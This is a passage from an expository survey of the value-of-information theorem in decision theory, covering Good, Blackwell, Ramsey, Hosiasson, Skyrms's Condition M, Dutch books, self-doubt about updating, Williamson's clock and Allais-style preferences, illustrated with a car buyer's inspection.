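Skyrms draws this picture for three acts, and he reproduces a similar diagram that Frank Ramsey drew in the 1920s. Ramsey had in mind an agent that sets a quantity, such as the size of a stake, and adjusts it a little whenever its credence shifts. The curve for such an agent has no straight stretches. Suppose a car owner must decide what fraction of the bill for a possible repair to put aside, and her loss is the square of the gap between that fraction and what she turns out to need, which is either all of the bill or none of it. If her credence that the repair is necessary is p, her best choice is to put aside the fraction p, and her expected loss is p(1 − p). At a credence of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.25. Evidence that is equally likely to move her credence to 0.4 or 0.6 reduces it to 0.24. The evidence is therefore worth something to her, although evidence this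 weak would often be worthless to someone who can only buy or refuse.

Ramsey also allowed for indirect evidence. His agent cares about one proposition but learns whether a second is true, which matters only because it changes the probability of the first. The gain is positive unless the second proposition is irrelevant to the first. The garage's report is indirect evidence, since the buyer cares about the car but learns only what the garage reports.

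### Blackwell's theorem

Good compared having information with having none. The statistician David Blackwell had already compared one experiment with another in 1951. An experiment in this sense gives each possible result a probability in each state, as the garage's inspection does.

Suppose a clerk passes on the garage's report but, in a quarter of cases chosen at random, writes down the opposite result. A sound car now gets a written pass with probability 0.65 and a faulty one with probability 0.35. The buyer still does best to follow the written result, but its value to her drops from 2 to 0.5. Statisticians call the clerk's version a garbling of the original because someone who had the original result could produce the clerk's version by adding noise, without knowing anything more about the car.

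*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states and proves Blackwell's theorem for finite cases. For two experiments, X and Y, the following are equivalent:

- Y is a garbling of X.
- Every agent that maximizes expected utility does at least as well with X as with Y, whatever its decision problem.
- Whatever the agent's prior credences, X spreads its later credences at least as widely as Y does around the same average. More exactly, every convex function of those credences has at least as high an average under X.

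One direction is easy to prove. An agent with the original report could garble it itself, so the garbled report gives it no options that the original doesn't. The convex curve leads to the same conclusion. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to prove, for two states, that garbling narrows the spread of later credences.

To prove the converse, suppose Y is not a garbling of X. Then some pattern of behaviour, meaning a probability for each act in each state, is possible with Y but not with X. The patterns possible with X form a closed convex set, so by a standard theorem of geometry, a flat boundary separates this set from the pattern outside it. That boundary corresponds to a list of numbers, one for each act in each state. An agent with these numbers as its utilities does better with Y than with X.

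Having no inspection is the extreme case of garbling, in which the clerk ignores the report and always writes "pass". Blackwell's theorem therefore implies that any experiment is at least as valuable as none. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) describes the non-negative value of new information as a simple case of the theorem.

Many pairs of experiments have no ranking. The mechanic's inspection would move the buyer's credence to 0.9 after a pass or 0.3 after a fail, and the garage's would move it to about 0.86 or 0.27. A pass is therefore stronger evidence if it comes from the mechanic, and a fail is stronger if it comes from the garage. By coincidence, both inspections are worth 2 to her. A more cautious buyer, for whom a faulty car is worth −70, needs a credence above 0.875 before she will buy, so the mechanic's inspection is worth 1 to her and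 the garage's nothing. A buyer for whom a faulty car is worth only −4 will buy unless her credence falls below about 0.286, so the garage's inspection is worth 0.08 to her and the mechanic's nothing. Which inspection is better depends on the buyer's existing utility function, even though neither inspection can harm any of the three buyers.

### Earlier proofs

Good claimed little originality for the theorem. Ramsey's version, a two-page manuscript called *Weight, or the Value of Knowledge*, was probably a response to Keynes. It stayed among his papers until Skyrms found it in 1986.

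In January 1931, Janina Hosiasson became the first to publish an argument of this kind. She was a logician from Warsaw who had just spent a year in Cambridge, where a friend of Ramsey's had shown her another of his unpublished papers. She acknowledged its influence. The Gestapo murdered her in Vilnius in 1942, and her argument had little influence on the later literature.

Hosiasson asked why people are more satisfied with a probability that takes more details into account. She compared two agents who make the same series of bets, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates her argument with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads with probability 0.8 and blue coins with probability 0.3, but the overall probability of heads is 0.5, so 40 of every 100 coins must be red. Suppose the agents bet on heads or tails, and each bet wins or loses one unit. An agent who cannot see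 the colours expects to break even. An agent who can see them bets heads on red and tails on blue, and expects to gain 0.6 units on each red coin and 0.4 on each blue one, or 48 units over 100 bets.

Pettigrew and Torsell disagree about how general Hosiasson's result is. Torsell considers Good's result more general because Hosiasson treated only a special series of bets. Pettigrew credits her with a lemma that compares any finer body of evidence with a coarser one, which includes Good's comparison with no evidence as a special case. Torsell seems to be measuring generality by the range of decisions covered, and Pettigrew by the range of evidence compared.

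Savage proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. At the 1957 conference whose proceedings contain Ayer's paper, the astronomer Ernst Öpik said he had a mathematical argument for the same result, though Torsell could find no published proof. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer analysed the value of sampling in 1961, and Dennis Lindley gave part of the proof in a 1965 textbook. Good cited both books. He thought his own contribution was to connect Carnap's principle with maximizing expected utility, which he said had been "overlooked by seventeen distinguished philosophers of science", meaning Ayer and those who discussed his paper.

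### Does it justify using all one's evidence?

Good anticipated the objection that his theorem is about evidence an agent could gather, while Carnap's principle is about evidence it already has. He suggested treating the existing evidence as a kind of record, so that consulting the record is itself an observation. If consulting it takes almost no effort, the theorem implies that the agent should continue until the record is exhausted. The condition about effort also deals with Suppes's scientists, who leave out data because processing all of it would be too much trouble.

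The reply works well for an unopened laboratory notebook. It is less convincing for evidence that has already shaped the agent's credences, because she would have to evaluate the decision using probabilities that exclude that evidence. The reply may still be enough to answer Ayer. A bettor who knows only about the jockey can use p₁ and her other probabilities given that knowledge to calculate that she should expect to do at least as well by finding out more before she bets. She can therefore justify consulting the larger body of evidence using only the smaller one, without a neutral standpoint from which to compare them.

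Good's answer is practical, and Hosiasson acknowledged that hers counted as an answer about knowledge only from a "pragmatistic" point of view. Explaining why a well-informed credence is better even when no decision depends on it requires a different argument. Schurz builds one on Good's proof in *The requirement of total evidence*, defending the requirement as the optimal policy for forming beliefs.

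### Bad luck and prices

True information can lead an agent who reasons correctly to a worse result. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors has a utility of 8 in any weather. Going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, for an expected utility of 7, so she would stay in. She then learns that it is not raining, which raises the expected utility of going out to 10, and she goes. It is windy, so she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had indoors.

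Before she found out whether it was raining, however, she was right to want to know. The information leaves her 2 worse off if it is windy and 6 better off if it is sunny, and makes no difference if it is raining, so its value is (6 − 2)/3, or about 1.3. Drawing conclusions about actual results from expectations requires a further assumption. In the first of her two arguments, Hosiasson assumed that the frequencies of heads would exactly match the probabilities. On that assumption, the agent who can see the colours finishes a hundred bets 48 units ahead. Hosiasson was dissatisfied with relying on this assumption, and her second argument compares only expected gains.

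If the garage charged a fee that the buyer valued at 1, the inspection would still be worthwhile, with an expected utility of 3 against 2 for buying at once. At a fee of 3, she should decline the inspection. The theorem guarantees only that the inspection's value before the fee is not negative, so she has to calculate that value to find the most she should pay.

Further information is often worth less than the first piece. Suppose a second garage offers the same test, and its errors are independent of the first garage's. With both reports, the buyer's expected utility is 4.32, only 0.32 more than with the first report alone. If the two reports conflict, her credence returns to 0.6 and she buys anyway. The theorem also doesn't recommend postponing a decision indefinitely. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and put off its choice. If it accepted every offer,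 it would never act, and it would do better to choose using what it knew at the start.

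## Which changes of belief count as learning

A pass from the garage or a strong enough pill could leave the car buyer with a credence of 0.86 that the car is sound. By Good's theorem, she should wait for the garage's report, while the proof about exchanges shows that the pill can't help her decide. We can use a single test to compare these and any other changes of belief.

### From reports to acts

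Suppose the garage has inspected the car and some process, such as careful reasoning, wishful thinking or a drug, then changes the buyer's credences. If the process affects her outcomes only through what she then does, only the act that follows each report matters for this decision. The process can therefore be treated as a map that assigns an act to each report, and with two reports and two acts there are four possible maps.

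As before, buying contributes 4 to her present expected utility after a pass and −2 after a fail, and refusing contributes nothing.

| What the process does | After a pass | After a fail | Present expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalizes on the report | Buy | Refuse | 4 |
| Makes her certain the car is sound | Buy | Buy | 2 |
| Makes her certain the car is faulty | Refuse | Refuse | 0 |
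| Reverses the report | Refuse | Buy | −2 |

In any decision, conditionalizing leads the agent, after each report, to the act that contributes most for that report, so no other map from reports to acts can have a higher total. The total for a process that works partly by chance is a weighted average of the totals for such maps, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The exchanges of functions assign the same act to every report, so none of them could raise the buyer's total above 2.

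Brown (1976) proved the general result in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, and Pettigrew restates it for updating plans. A plan is available to an agent if it never requires different credences in situations where the evidence is the same. When the evidence is a member of a partition, no available plan has a higher present expected utility than conditionalizing, and any plan that departs from it does strictly worse in some decision. In other decisions the departure may do no harm. If a pass raised the buyer's credence to 0.95 instead of 0.86, for example, she would still buy. But the more cautious buyer, for whom a faulty car is worth −70, should refuse at 0.86 and would buy at 0.95, for an expected utility of 0.48 · 10 − 0.08 · 70 = −0.8.

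The buyer who becomes certain that the car is sound will later value her purchase at 10, but this gives her no reason to undergo the change. She would value it at 10 whether the car was sound or faulty, so her valuation is no evidence about the car. She can predict now that she will value the purchase at 10 and still have a four in ten chance of getting −10.

### Condition M

The buyer often can't list the possible reports in advance, or say how an experience will work on her. Skyrms therefore looks for a test that treats the process as a closed box and considers only which credences may come out of it. His Condition M is that, for every probability function Q that the agent thinks she may have later,

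P(A | my later function is Q) = Q(A).

The buyer's present credence in A, given that her later credence in A will be r, must be r. The inspection meets this condition. If she will end up at 0.86, the car must have passed, and her present credence that the car is sound, given that it passes, is 0.86. The process that makes her certain the car is sound does not meet the condition. She will be certain in any case, so her present credence that the car is sound, given that she will be certain, is still 0.6.

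Averaging both sides over the functions she might end up with gives a simpler equation, in which r₁, r₂ and so on are her possible later credences in A:

P(A) = P(later credence is r₁) · r₁ + P(later credence is r₂) · r₂ + …

Her present credence therefore equals her expected later credence. This consequence is weaker than Condition M, as an example from Pettigrew shows. Someone thinks rain and no rain are equally likely, and knows that if she investigates, she will become certain of whichever is false. Her expected later credence in rain is 0.5, the same as her present credence. But she is already sure that if she can then bet 1 at even odds on either outcome, she will confidently bet on the wrong one and lose.

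Skyrms proves that Condition M is all that Good's theorem requires of a change in belief. If an agent's later credences average out to her present ones, the argument from the convex curve shows that her later scores are on average at least as high as her present score. Condition M also ensures that, given that she will have the function Q, she now expects from her later choice exactly what she will expect from it then. In the rain case, her later credences average out to her present ones, but her later scores are no guide to the value of her later choices.

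An agent who conditionalizes on the true member of a partition automatically satisfies Condition M. Conversely, if an agent satisfies Condition M and has finitely many possible later functions, her beliefs change as if she had conditionalized on a proposition of the form "my later function will be Q".

### Sirens, mindworms and good news

In Skyrms's version of the story, Ulysses believes that the sirens' song makes sailors stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. He can't describe in advance what he will hear, so he has no list of propositions to conditionalize on. He can still apply Condition M, and the change he expects fails it. His present credence in the danger, conditional on his later credence being below 0.1, is well above 0.1, because the song has no effect on the rocks. He therefore arranges not to hear the song, and to be unable to steer the ship if he hears it anyway.

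In Skyrms's other example, you are the prisoner of Khan, who is about to put a mindworm into your brain. You firmly believe that it will make you conditionalize on the denial of whatever result an experiment gives. For the car buyer, this is the process that reverses the report. After a pass her credence would fall to 0.27 and she would refuse, and after a fail it would rise to 0.86 and she would buy. The garage's report is still free and as accurate as before, but if she expects the mindworm she should buy now, because buying now has an expected value of 2 and waiting for the report has an expected value of −2.

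Condition M also applies to thinking, where nothing new comes in from outside. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for credences that change because someone has worked something out. Suppose the buyer plans to spend the evening listing reasons why the car is probably sound, and is sure that she will finish with a credence of 0.9. If this thinking counts as learning, her credence should already be 0.9. In Skyrms's words, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." The present expected utility of any act must equal the agent's present expectation of its expected utility after deliberation, so she can't design a deliberation to produce good news. She can expect to learn from a calculation only if she is unsure how it will come out.

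A buyer who conditionalizes at each step can't expect to raise her confidence that a car is sound by seeking good news selectively. For example, she might accept the first report if the car passes but ask for a second, independent test if it fails.

| Reports | Probability | Later credence in a sound car |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Fail, then pass | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Fail, then fail | 0.28 | 0.09 |

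She now has a 72 per cent chance of finishing with a credence of 0.6 or more, compared with 56 per cent after a single test. But her average final credence is still 0.6, because two fails push her credence much lower than one would. The biased search also raises her expected utility from 4 to 4.32. It would mislead her only if she forgot how she had searched, or gave the second fail too little weight.

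### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Much experience doesn't produce the certainty that conditionalization requires. Suppose the garage telephones and the line is so bad that the buyer is only 90 per cent sure she heard "pass". Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, called probability kinematics. The agent keeps her credences conditional on each possible report and reweights them by her new credences in the reports. Her credence that the car is sound becomes

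0.9 · 0.86 + 0.1 · 0.27 ≈ 0.80.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended Good's theorem to agents who update in this way. Skyrms sketches the argument. No proposition expresses exactly what the buyer heard, but "I will end up 90 per cent sure of a pass" is a proposition, and she can have a credence in it before the telephone rings. If she satisfies Condition M and will update by Jeffrey's rule, her present credences have the same structure as if she were going to learn such a proposition for certain and conditionalize on it. Good's proof then applies, with these propositions in place of the reports.

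Suppose the call will leave her either 90 per cent or 10 per cent sure of a pass. Her present credence in a pass is 0.56, so Condition M requires her to give probability 0.575 to ending up 90 per cent sure. She would buy if she were 90 per cent sure and refuse if she were 10 per cent sure, for an expected utility of about 3.4. Because the line is bad, this is less than the 4 she would expect from a clear call, but it is still more than she would expect from buying at once.

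### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair or favourable but that together guarantee her a loss. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) describes a version for conditionalization in which an agent chooses once before the evidence arrives and once after, and the two choices together are certain to leave her worse off than others she could have made. Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen constructed such books against anyone who violates Condition M.

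Suppose Ulysses thinks he is equally likely to hear the song or miss it. His present credence in the danger, given that he hears the song, is 0.95, but if he hears it, his credence will drop to 0.05. A bookmaker who knows no more than Ulysses does can exploit him with the following bets.

1. Before the voyage, the bookmaker sells him for 95 a ticket that pays 100 if the rocks are dangerous, with a full refund if he doesn't hear the song. By his present credences this price is fair.
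2. The bookmaker also offers him an even bet of 45 that he will hear the song, which he considers fair too.
3. If he hears the song, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 5, which is now a fair price in his eyes.

If Ulysses hears the song, he loses 90 on the ticket and wins 45 on the side bet. If he doesn't, he gets his refund and loses 45 on the side bet. He loses a net 45 either way, whatever the rocks are like.

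Skyrms adds the converse for an agent with finitely many possible later credence functions. If her credences today are coherent and satisfy Condition M, no such book is possible. A bettor could use conditional bets today to achieve anything he could achieve by betting with her today and again tomorrow, and he cannot make a book from today's bets if her credences are coherent.

Ulysses' loss shows that his present credences and his later ones don't fit together, but his present ones may still be sensible. He would be foolish to lower his credence in the danger now merely to match what the sirens will make him believe. He should instead keep his later self away from the bookmaker. So Condition M shouldn't be required of every change of belief an agent predicts in herself, but it is a good test of which of those changes she regards as learning. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*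 (Spohn 2023) similarly describes van Fraassen's closely related reflection principle as a principle about learning, or about favourable changes of belief in general.

### Reflection and trust

Condition M guarantees that waiting for a change of belief does no harm, but some changes that violate it are harmless too. For example, a stubborn buyer's credence might move in the right direction but not far enough, from 0.6 to 0.8 after a pass and to 0.4 after a fail. Her present credence, conditional on ending up at 0.8, is 0.86, so she violates Condition M. Still, the report can't hurt her in any decision about the car. If at 0.8 she prefers a new act to the one she would have chosen at 0.6, the new act's advantage was zero or negative at 0.6 and is positive at 0.8. Because that advantage is linear in her credence, it would be even greater at 0.86, the credence she ought to have.

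Pettigrew therefore distinguishes several principles. Strong Reflection is van Fraassen's original principle and has the same form as Condition M. Weak Reflection requires only that present credences be some weighted average of the possible later ones, with any weights. If an agent violates it, there is some pair of acts where she prefers one now but will prefer the other later, whatever happens. But the person who always becomes certain of the false answer about rain satisfies Weak Reflection, so it does not guarantee that waiting is safe.

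Kevin Dorst and colleagues found the exact condition, which they call Total Trust. For example, on the supposition that her later function will put the expected rainfall in Santiago next May at 5 millimetres or more, the agent must now expect at least 5 millimetres. The same must hold for every other quantity and threshold. If it does, she now expects to do at least as well in every decision by waiting for her later function as by choosing now. If it fails for any quantity and threshold, there is a decision in which she expects to do worse by waiting. The stubborn buyer meets this condition, but Ulysses and the mindworm's victim don't.

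One can also use the theorem in reverse, to define learning. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) explores the idea that learning is, at least in part, a change of belief that doesn't foreseeably lead to harmful decisions, and derives from it a principle that present credences equal expected later ones. Pettigrew thinks this standard is too strict. He uses Timothy Williamson's example of a clock with no numerals and a single hand that points to one of twelve positions. A person who looks can tell only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two neighbouring positions. If it is at 2, she learns that it is at 1, 2 or 3, and becomes twice as confident that the number is odd as that it is even. Wherever the hand is, looking makes her favour the wrong answer in this way. Someone about to bet on odd or even should therefore not look, although looking would give her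 true information and rule out nine positions.

Pettigrew is right that this person would learn something. If she were betting on whether the hand was between 1 and 6 or between 7 and 12, she could win every time by glancing at it. A more careful version of the proposal would count a change of belief as learning about some questions and not others. For the car buyer, who has only one question, the two versions give the same result.

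### Rules that always profit from more information

The stubborn buyer never does worse with a report than without one, but she can do worse with a better report than with a poorer one. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer 2026) gives an example, adapted here to cars. A buyer's credence that a car is sound is 0.5. A sound car is worth 20 to her and a faulty one −30, so she should buy only if her credence is above 0.6. Whatever she learns, her credence moves only half as far as it should.

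A crude inspection would put a Bayesian's credence at 0 with probability 1/3 and at 0.75 with probability 2/3. After the better result, this buyer's credence rises only to 0.625, but that is enough for her to buy, and her expected utility is 5. A finer inspection splits the better result in two, putting a Bayesian's credence at 0.625 or 0.875 with probability 1/3 each. The buyer's credence becomes 0.5625 or 0.6875 instead. At 0.5625 she wrongly refuses to buy, so her expected utility falls to about 4.6. A Bayesian would have an expected utility of 5 with either inspection.

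Whitmeyer calls an updating rule Blackwell monotone if a more informative experiment, in Blackwell's sense, never gives the agent less expected utility in any decision. The rule is strictly Blackwell monotone if every increase in information also raises expected utility in some decision. He proves that Bayes' rule is the only strictly Blackwell-monotone rule among those that systematically distort beliefs. Under such rules, the agent's later credences depend only on what the Bayesian credences would have been, not on which experiment produced them. Halfway updating is one of these rules, as are most of the non-Bayesian rules that economists have studied.

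Without these restrictions, rules other than Bayes' can be Blackwell monotone. With only two states, an agent who updates correctly but never lets her credence go above 0.9 or below 0.1 is Blackwell monotone. She isn't strictly so, because her credence is 0.9 whether it should be 0.93 or 0.97, and an inspection that would separate the two can't help her in any decision. Whitmeyer also constructs a strictly monotone rule that isn't Bayes' rule, by letting such limits widen as the experiment becomes more informative. That rule is outside the class, since the same report can lead to different credences in different experiments. Bayes' rule becomes unique again if an uninformative experiment must leave credences unchanged and a report must have the same effect in two experiments whenever its probability in each state is the same in both.

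So far, the standard for judging the agent's choices has been her Bayesian credences, which are her present conditional probabilities. If we judge her choices by whatever credences she ends up with, more information always helps her under a wider set of rules, namely those that rescale and shift the Bayesian credences by fixed amounts without making different credences equal. Halfway updating is one of these rules. By her own later credences, the buyer above scores the finer inspection at about 1.5 and the crude one at 0.8, so she would think the extra detail had helped her when it had left her 0.4 worse off by the Bayesian standard. Whitmeyer's result shows how few systematic errors are compatible with always gaining from better evidence by the Bayesian standard. It isn't an independent proof that conditionalizing is right, because that standard already uses the probabilities that conditionalizing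 would produce.

### Doubts about one's own updating

Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a rational agent shouldn't be certain she will conditionalize, although the proof of Good's theorem assumes that she is. Whether she will is an empirical matter that depends, among other things, on her not having a stroke. She also has evidence that she is a person, and people commit well-known fallacies. If she gave failure a probability of zero and did conditionalize, no later evidence could make her doubt herself, not even learning that she had taken a drug that impairs reasoning. She can have a duty to conditionalize and still doubt that she will, just as someone can plan to run ten kilometres and doubt that she will finish.

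In Neth's example, Ann knows that a fair coin will be flipped twice. She can bet on either side for the second flip, winning 1 if right and losing 2 if wrong, or she can decline to bet. Declining is best, since each bet has an expected utility of −0.5. She may see the first flip before choosing. If she conditionalizes, seeing it won't affect her choice. But she thinks she has probability ε of committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case heads on the first flip would make her 90 per cent confident of tails on the second, and she would bet. Seeing the first flip therefore has an expected utility of −ε/2, so she should decline to look.

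Neth adds a case in which looking could help Ann, since it could not in the previous one. The coin now has an unknown bias, and seeing one flip should raise her credence that the next will land the same way to 2/3. She can make a mild bet, which wins or loses 1, or a wild one, which wins 2 or loses 10. At a credence of 2/3, the mild bet has an expected value of 1/3 and the wild one −2. She ought to make the mild bet, but if she overreacts to the flip she will make the wild one. (Neth has her credence rise to 0.9, but the two bets tie there, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.) If her chance of overreacting is ε, the expected value of looking is (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, which is negative when ε is greater than 1/7.

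Neth also proves that any doubt about her own updating, however small, makes an agent refuse free information in some decision. The proof assumes that her errors are unrelated to which act is really best, which excludes someone whose errors happen to favor the best act. On the same assumption, such doubt never makes information more valuable. For example, if a report should take her credence to 0.6 but she fears it will take it to 0.7, the decision could be whether to accept a bet that is worth accepting only above 0.65. After reading the report, she would lose by accepting the bet if she erred and gain nothing if she didn't.

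This general result is less alarming than it sounds, because it relies on decisions in which the information would be useless to a correct reasoner. Where information is useful, a small doubt rarely outweighs the benefit. If the car buyer gives the mindworm a probability of ε, waiting for the report has an expected utility of 4(1 − ε) − 2ε, and she should wait unless ε is above 1/3. Larger doubts do occur, and Neth gives a plausible account of how they explain why teachers grade papers without names and why investors avoid checking their shares every day.

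A defender of Good can reply that Ann is refusing to leave her decision to a later self she doesn't trust, more than she is refusing information. Her present credence in tails, conditional on her later being 90 per cent confident of tails, is still one half, so the change she fears fails Condition M. Her case also violates the theorem's requirement of dynamic consistency. If Ann could settle her plan in advance, looking would not make her worse off in expectation. With the biased coin, she could commit to a mild bet on whichever side came up, and would expect 1/3 however confused she later became. Ahmed and Salow replace the advice to look before you leap with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking is only one way of doing that. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) has a parallel result for agents with a set of probability functions,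 which is that free information can harm them if they cannot ignore it.

The reply saves the theorem, which Neth doesn't dispute, but not the general claim that rational agents may always accept free information. The information is free by Good's own standard, because Ann's acts and utilities are the same whether she looks or not. People also often have no way to bind themselves. Some decision theorists reject rivals of expected utility theory because those rivals sometimes recommend refusing free information. Neth points out that maximizing expected utility can recommend the same to anyone who doubts her own reasoning. The car buyer at least has an easy remedy if she distrusts herself. Before the garage calls, she can tell a friend to buy the car if it passes and to walk away if it fails.

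## Cases where free information looks bad to a single decision-maker

Ann refused to look at the first coin flip because she doubted that she would conditionalize. An agent without such doubts can still have reason to refuse free information if another premise of Good's proof fails, such as the premise that looking doesn't change the world.

### Looking that changes the world

Pruss (2026) imagines someone who will be allowed to bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of gasoline in its tank. She could start the engine and read the gauge, but the engine would burn some of the gasoline. If the tank holds barely more than ten gallons, starting the engine may make her lose the bet.

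In an example of Teddy Seidenfeld's, an agent can observe a variable that is irrelevant to the state she cares about, but observing it lowers the probability of the state she favours from 0.75 to 0.60. Suppose she can bet on that state, winning 1 if it occurs and losing 1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 if she doesn't look and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2 if she does. She should bet without looking, and she should be willing to pay up to 0.3 to do so.

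This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Good's proof uses the same state probabilities whether or not the agent looks. Redefining the table's columns helps here, as it did for the student deciding whether to study. Suppose looking can prevent the favoured result but never cause it. Then the favoured result would occur whether or not she looked (probability 0.60), only if she didn't look (0.15), or in neither case (0.25). In the second case, betting after looking has a worse outcome than betting at once, so looking isn't free.

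Looking can still be worth the harm it does. If the same observation also revealed whether the favoured state was actual, the agent would bet only when it was. She would then expect 0.6, more than the 0.5 she expects from betting at once. Pruss would like a version of the theorem that covers performing an experiment as well as simply finding something out. He notes that it would have to exclude any dependence between whether the agent performs the experiment and what her bets pay.

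### The unmarked clock

Looking at a clock doesn't move its hand, but the person in Williamson's example also has reason not to look, because a glance leads them to favour the wrong answer about whether the hand is at an odd or even number. Ahmed and Salow turn this example into a sure loss. Their clock has sixty positions instead of twelve, and the observer can buy either of two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd number, and the other if it is at an even number. Before she looks, each ticket is worth 50 cents to her, so she buys neither.

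Suppose the hand is at 53. If she looks, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the even ticket is worth 67 cents to her. She buys it for 60 cents and loses the money. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* reduces the clock to four positions in a circle, so that every possibility fits in a small table.

| Hand at | She learns that it is at | Credence in even | Ticket she buys | Result |
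|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1 or 2 | 2/3 | Even | −60 cents |
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 | Odd | −60 cents |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2/3 | Even | −60 cents |
| 4 | 3, 4 or 1 | 1/3 | Odd | −60 cents |

She can work all this out in advance, so she should decline to look. Good's proof doesn't apply because the four findings overlap. Each has a prior probability of 3/4, so their probabilities add up to 3, and summing over them as in the proof would count every position three times.

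The example works only if she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. If she knew that she had learned "1, 2 or 3" and nothing more, she could infer that the hand was at 2, since only there would she learn exactly that. Many people find it natural to think that one can always tell what one's evidence is, in which case the table must misdescribe what she learns. Ahmed and Salow think it is equally natural to say that a glance can't reveal the hand's exact position, even to someone who knows the set-up. Cohen and Comesaña describe the clock in a way that agrees with Good's theorem, and Hawthorne, Magidor and Williamson have criticized their description. Ahmed and Salow don't try to settle the dispute. They conclude only that the theorem is not a platitude if it depends on how this dispute is resolved.

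A critic might also ask how anyone can act on evidence without knowing that she has it. One reply uses an ancient example from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A dog chasing its quarry comes to a place where three paths meet, smells that the quarry didn't take either of the first two, and sets off down the third. The dog acts sensibly, although it has no opinion about what it believes.

A more modest objection is that the observer would notice which ticket she wanted. In the original example, this would keep her from buying a losing ticket, since she wants the odd ticket only when the hand is at an even number. So they alter the example to let her see the hand for slightly longer if it is at an odd number. The extra time is enough for her to identify the hand's position but too short for her to notice. She will then want the odd ticket wherever the hand is, so she learns nothing about its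 position from wanting it. Looking gives her an even chance of winning 40 cents or losing 60, which is still worse than not looking.

The result also depends on how she spreads her credence. If an observer looked at a hand pointing to 52 and gave 52 a credence of 0.8 and its neighbours 0.1 each, she would buy the right ticket, and looking would be a good idea. If she gave each neighbour more than 0.25, she would again face a sure loss at some ticket price. With 0.4 in the middle and 0.3 on either side, for example, a price of 55 cents would be enough. Whether anyone's eyesight works like this is an empirical question, and the loss also requires a bet whose result changes with every step of the hand. The clock is therefore a weak reason to avoid looking at things in everyday life, but a better reason to doubt that the theorem holds for every kind of observation.

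### Preferences that violate independence

Allais's gambles, which Savage at first answered inconsistently, make free information look bad even when the evidence forms a partition. In one version, a fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
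| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B and also prefer D, a certain million, to C. No utility function yields both preferences. A and C have the same prizes for numbers 1 to 11, and so do B and D. For higher numbers, A pays the same as B, and C the same as D. The difference in expected utility between A and B must therefore equal the difference between C and D. The two preferences violate the independence axiom, which is close to Savage's sure-thing principle, because they depend on the prizes in the last column, which are the same for both options in each pair.

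Suppose that someone with these preferences can find out, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, her choice makes no difference. If it isn't, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D, so she will either go for the five million in both choices or take the certain million in both. Ahmed and Salow point out that in one of the two choices she will then be willing to take the option she now rejects. For example, if she would go for the five million, finding out before she chooses between C and D would lead her to choose C. She now prefers D, so she would rather not find out.

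Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory permits such preferences. The agent starts with the worst outcome of an act and adds each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is her probability of getting at least that much and r expresses her attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that aren't certain count for less. Ye gives an example with r(p) = p² and two lotteries.

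| | Probability 1/6 | Probability 1/3 | Probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe lottery | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Risky lottery | −1 | 4 | 0 |

At present the agent prefers the safe lottery:

Safe: 0 + (1/2)² · 1 + (1/6)² · 1 ≈ 0.28

Risky: −1 + (5/6)² · 1 + (1/3)² · 4 ≈ 0.14

She can find out for free whether the state in the last column is actual. If it is, she gets 0 from either lottery. If it isn't, the probabilities of the other two columns rise to 1/3 and 2/3, and her ranking changes:

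Safe: 1 + (1/3)² · 1 ≈ 1.11

Risky: −1 + (2/3)² · 5 ≈ 1.22

So if she looks, she will get the risky lottery's outcomes in every column. By her present standard these are worth 0.14, and she can have 0.28 by choosing now, so she should refuse the information. An agent with r(p) = p would value the safe lottery at 0.67 and the risky one at 1.17, so that agent would choose the risky lottery with or without the information and lose nothing by looking.

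Peter Wakker identified the general pattern in 1988. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, but prefers a gamble that gives her b if some event occurs to one that gives her a if it occurs, where both gambles have the same outcome otherwise. If she learns that the event has occurred, she will choose a, although before learning this she prefers the plan of choosing b.

Critics of such theories say that this makes people exploitable, since a bookmaker could charge the Allais chooser a dollar to withhold the information. Ahmed and Salow collect several answers. One is that few, if any, bookmakers know a person's preferences that well. Another, given by some philosophers, is that the chooser doesn't waste her dollar, because she could never have had D for free. She knew she wouldn't choose it once she had the information. Ahmed and Salow also warn against defending independence by saying that free evidence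 is obviously worth having. Evidence can move a credence away from the truth, and someone who dislikes risk may reasonably give that danger more weight than expected utility theory does.

A different reply is to keep the risk-weighted preferences and change how the agent carries out plans. The agent described above is a sophisticated chooser, who predicts what she will want later and takes it as given. A resolute chooser picks the best plan in advance and follows it. She can look and then take the safe lottery whatever she finds, so the information does her no harm. Ye builds on this idea with the principle that more evidence is always at least as good as less for an agent who is certain to follow the plan that was best beforehand.

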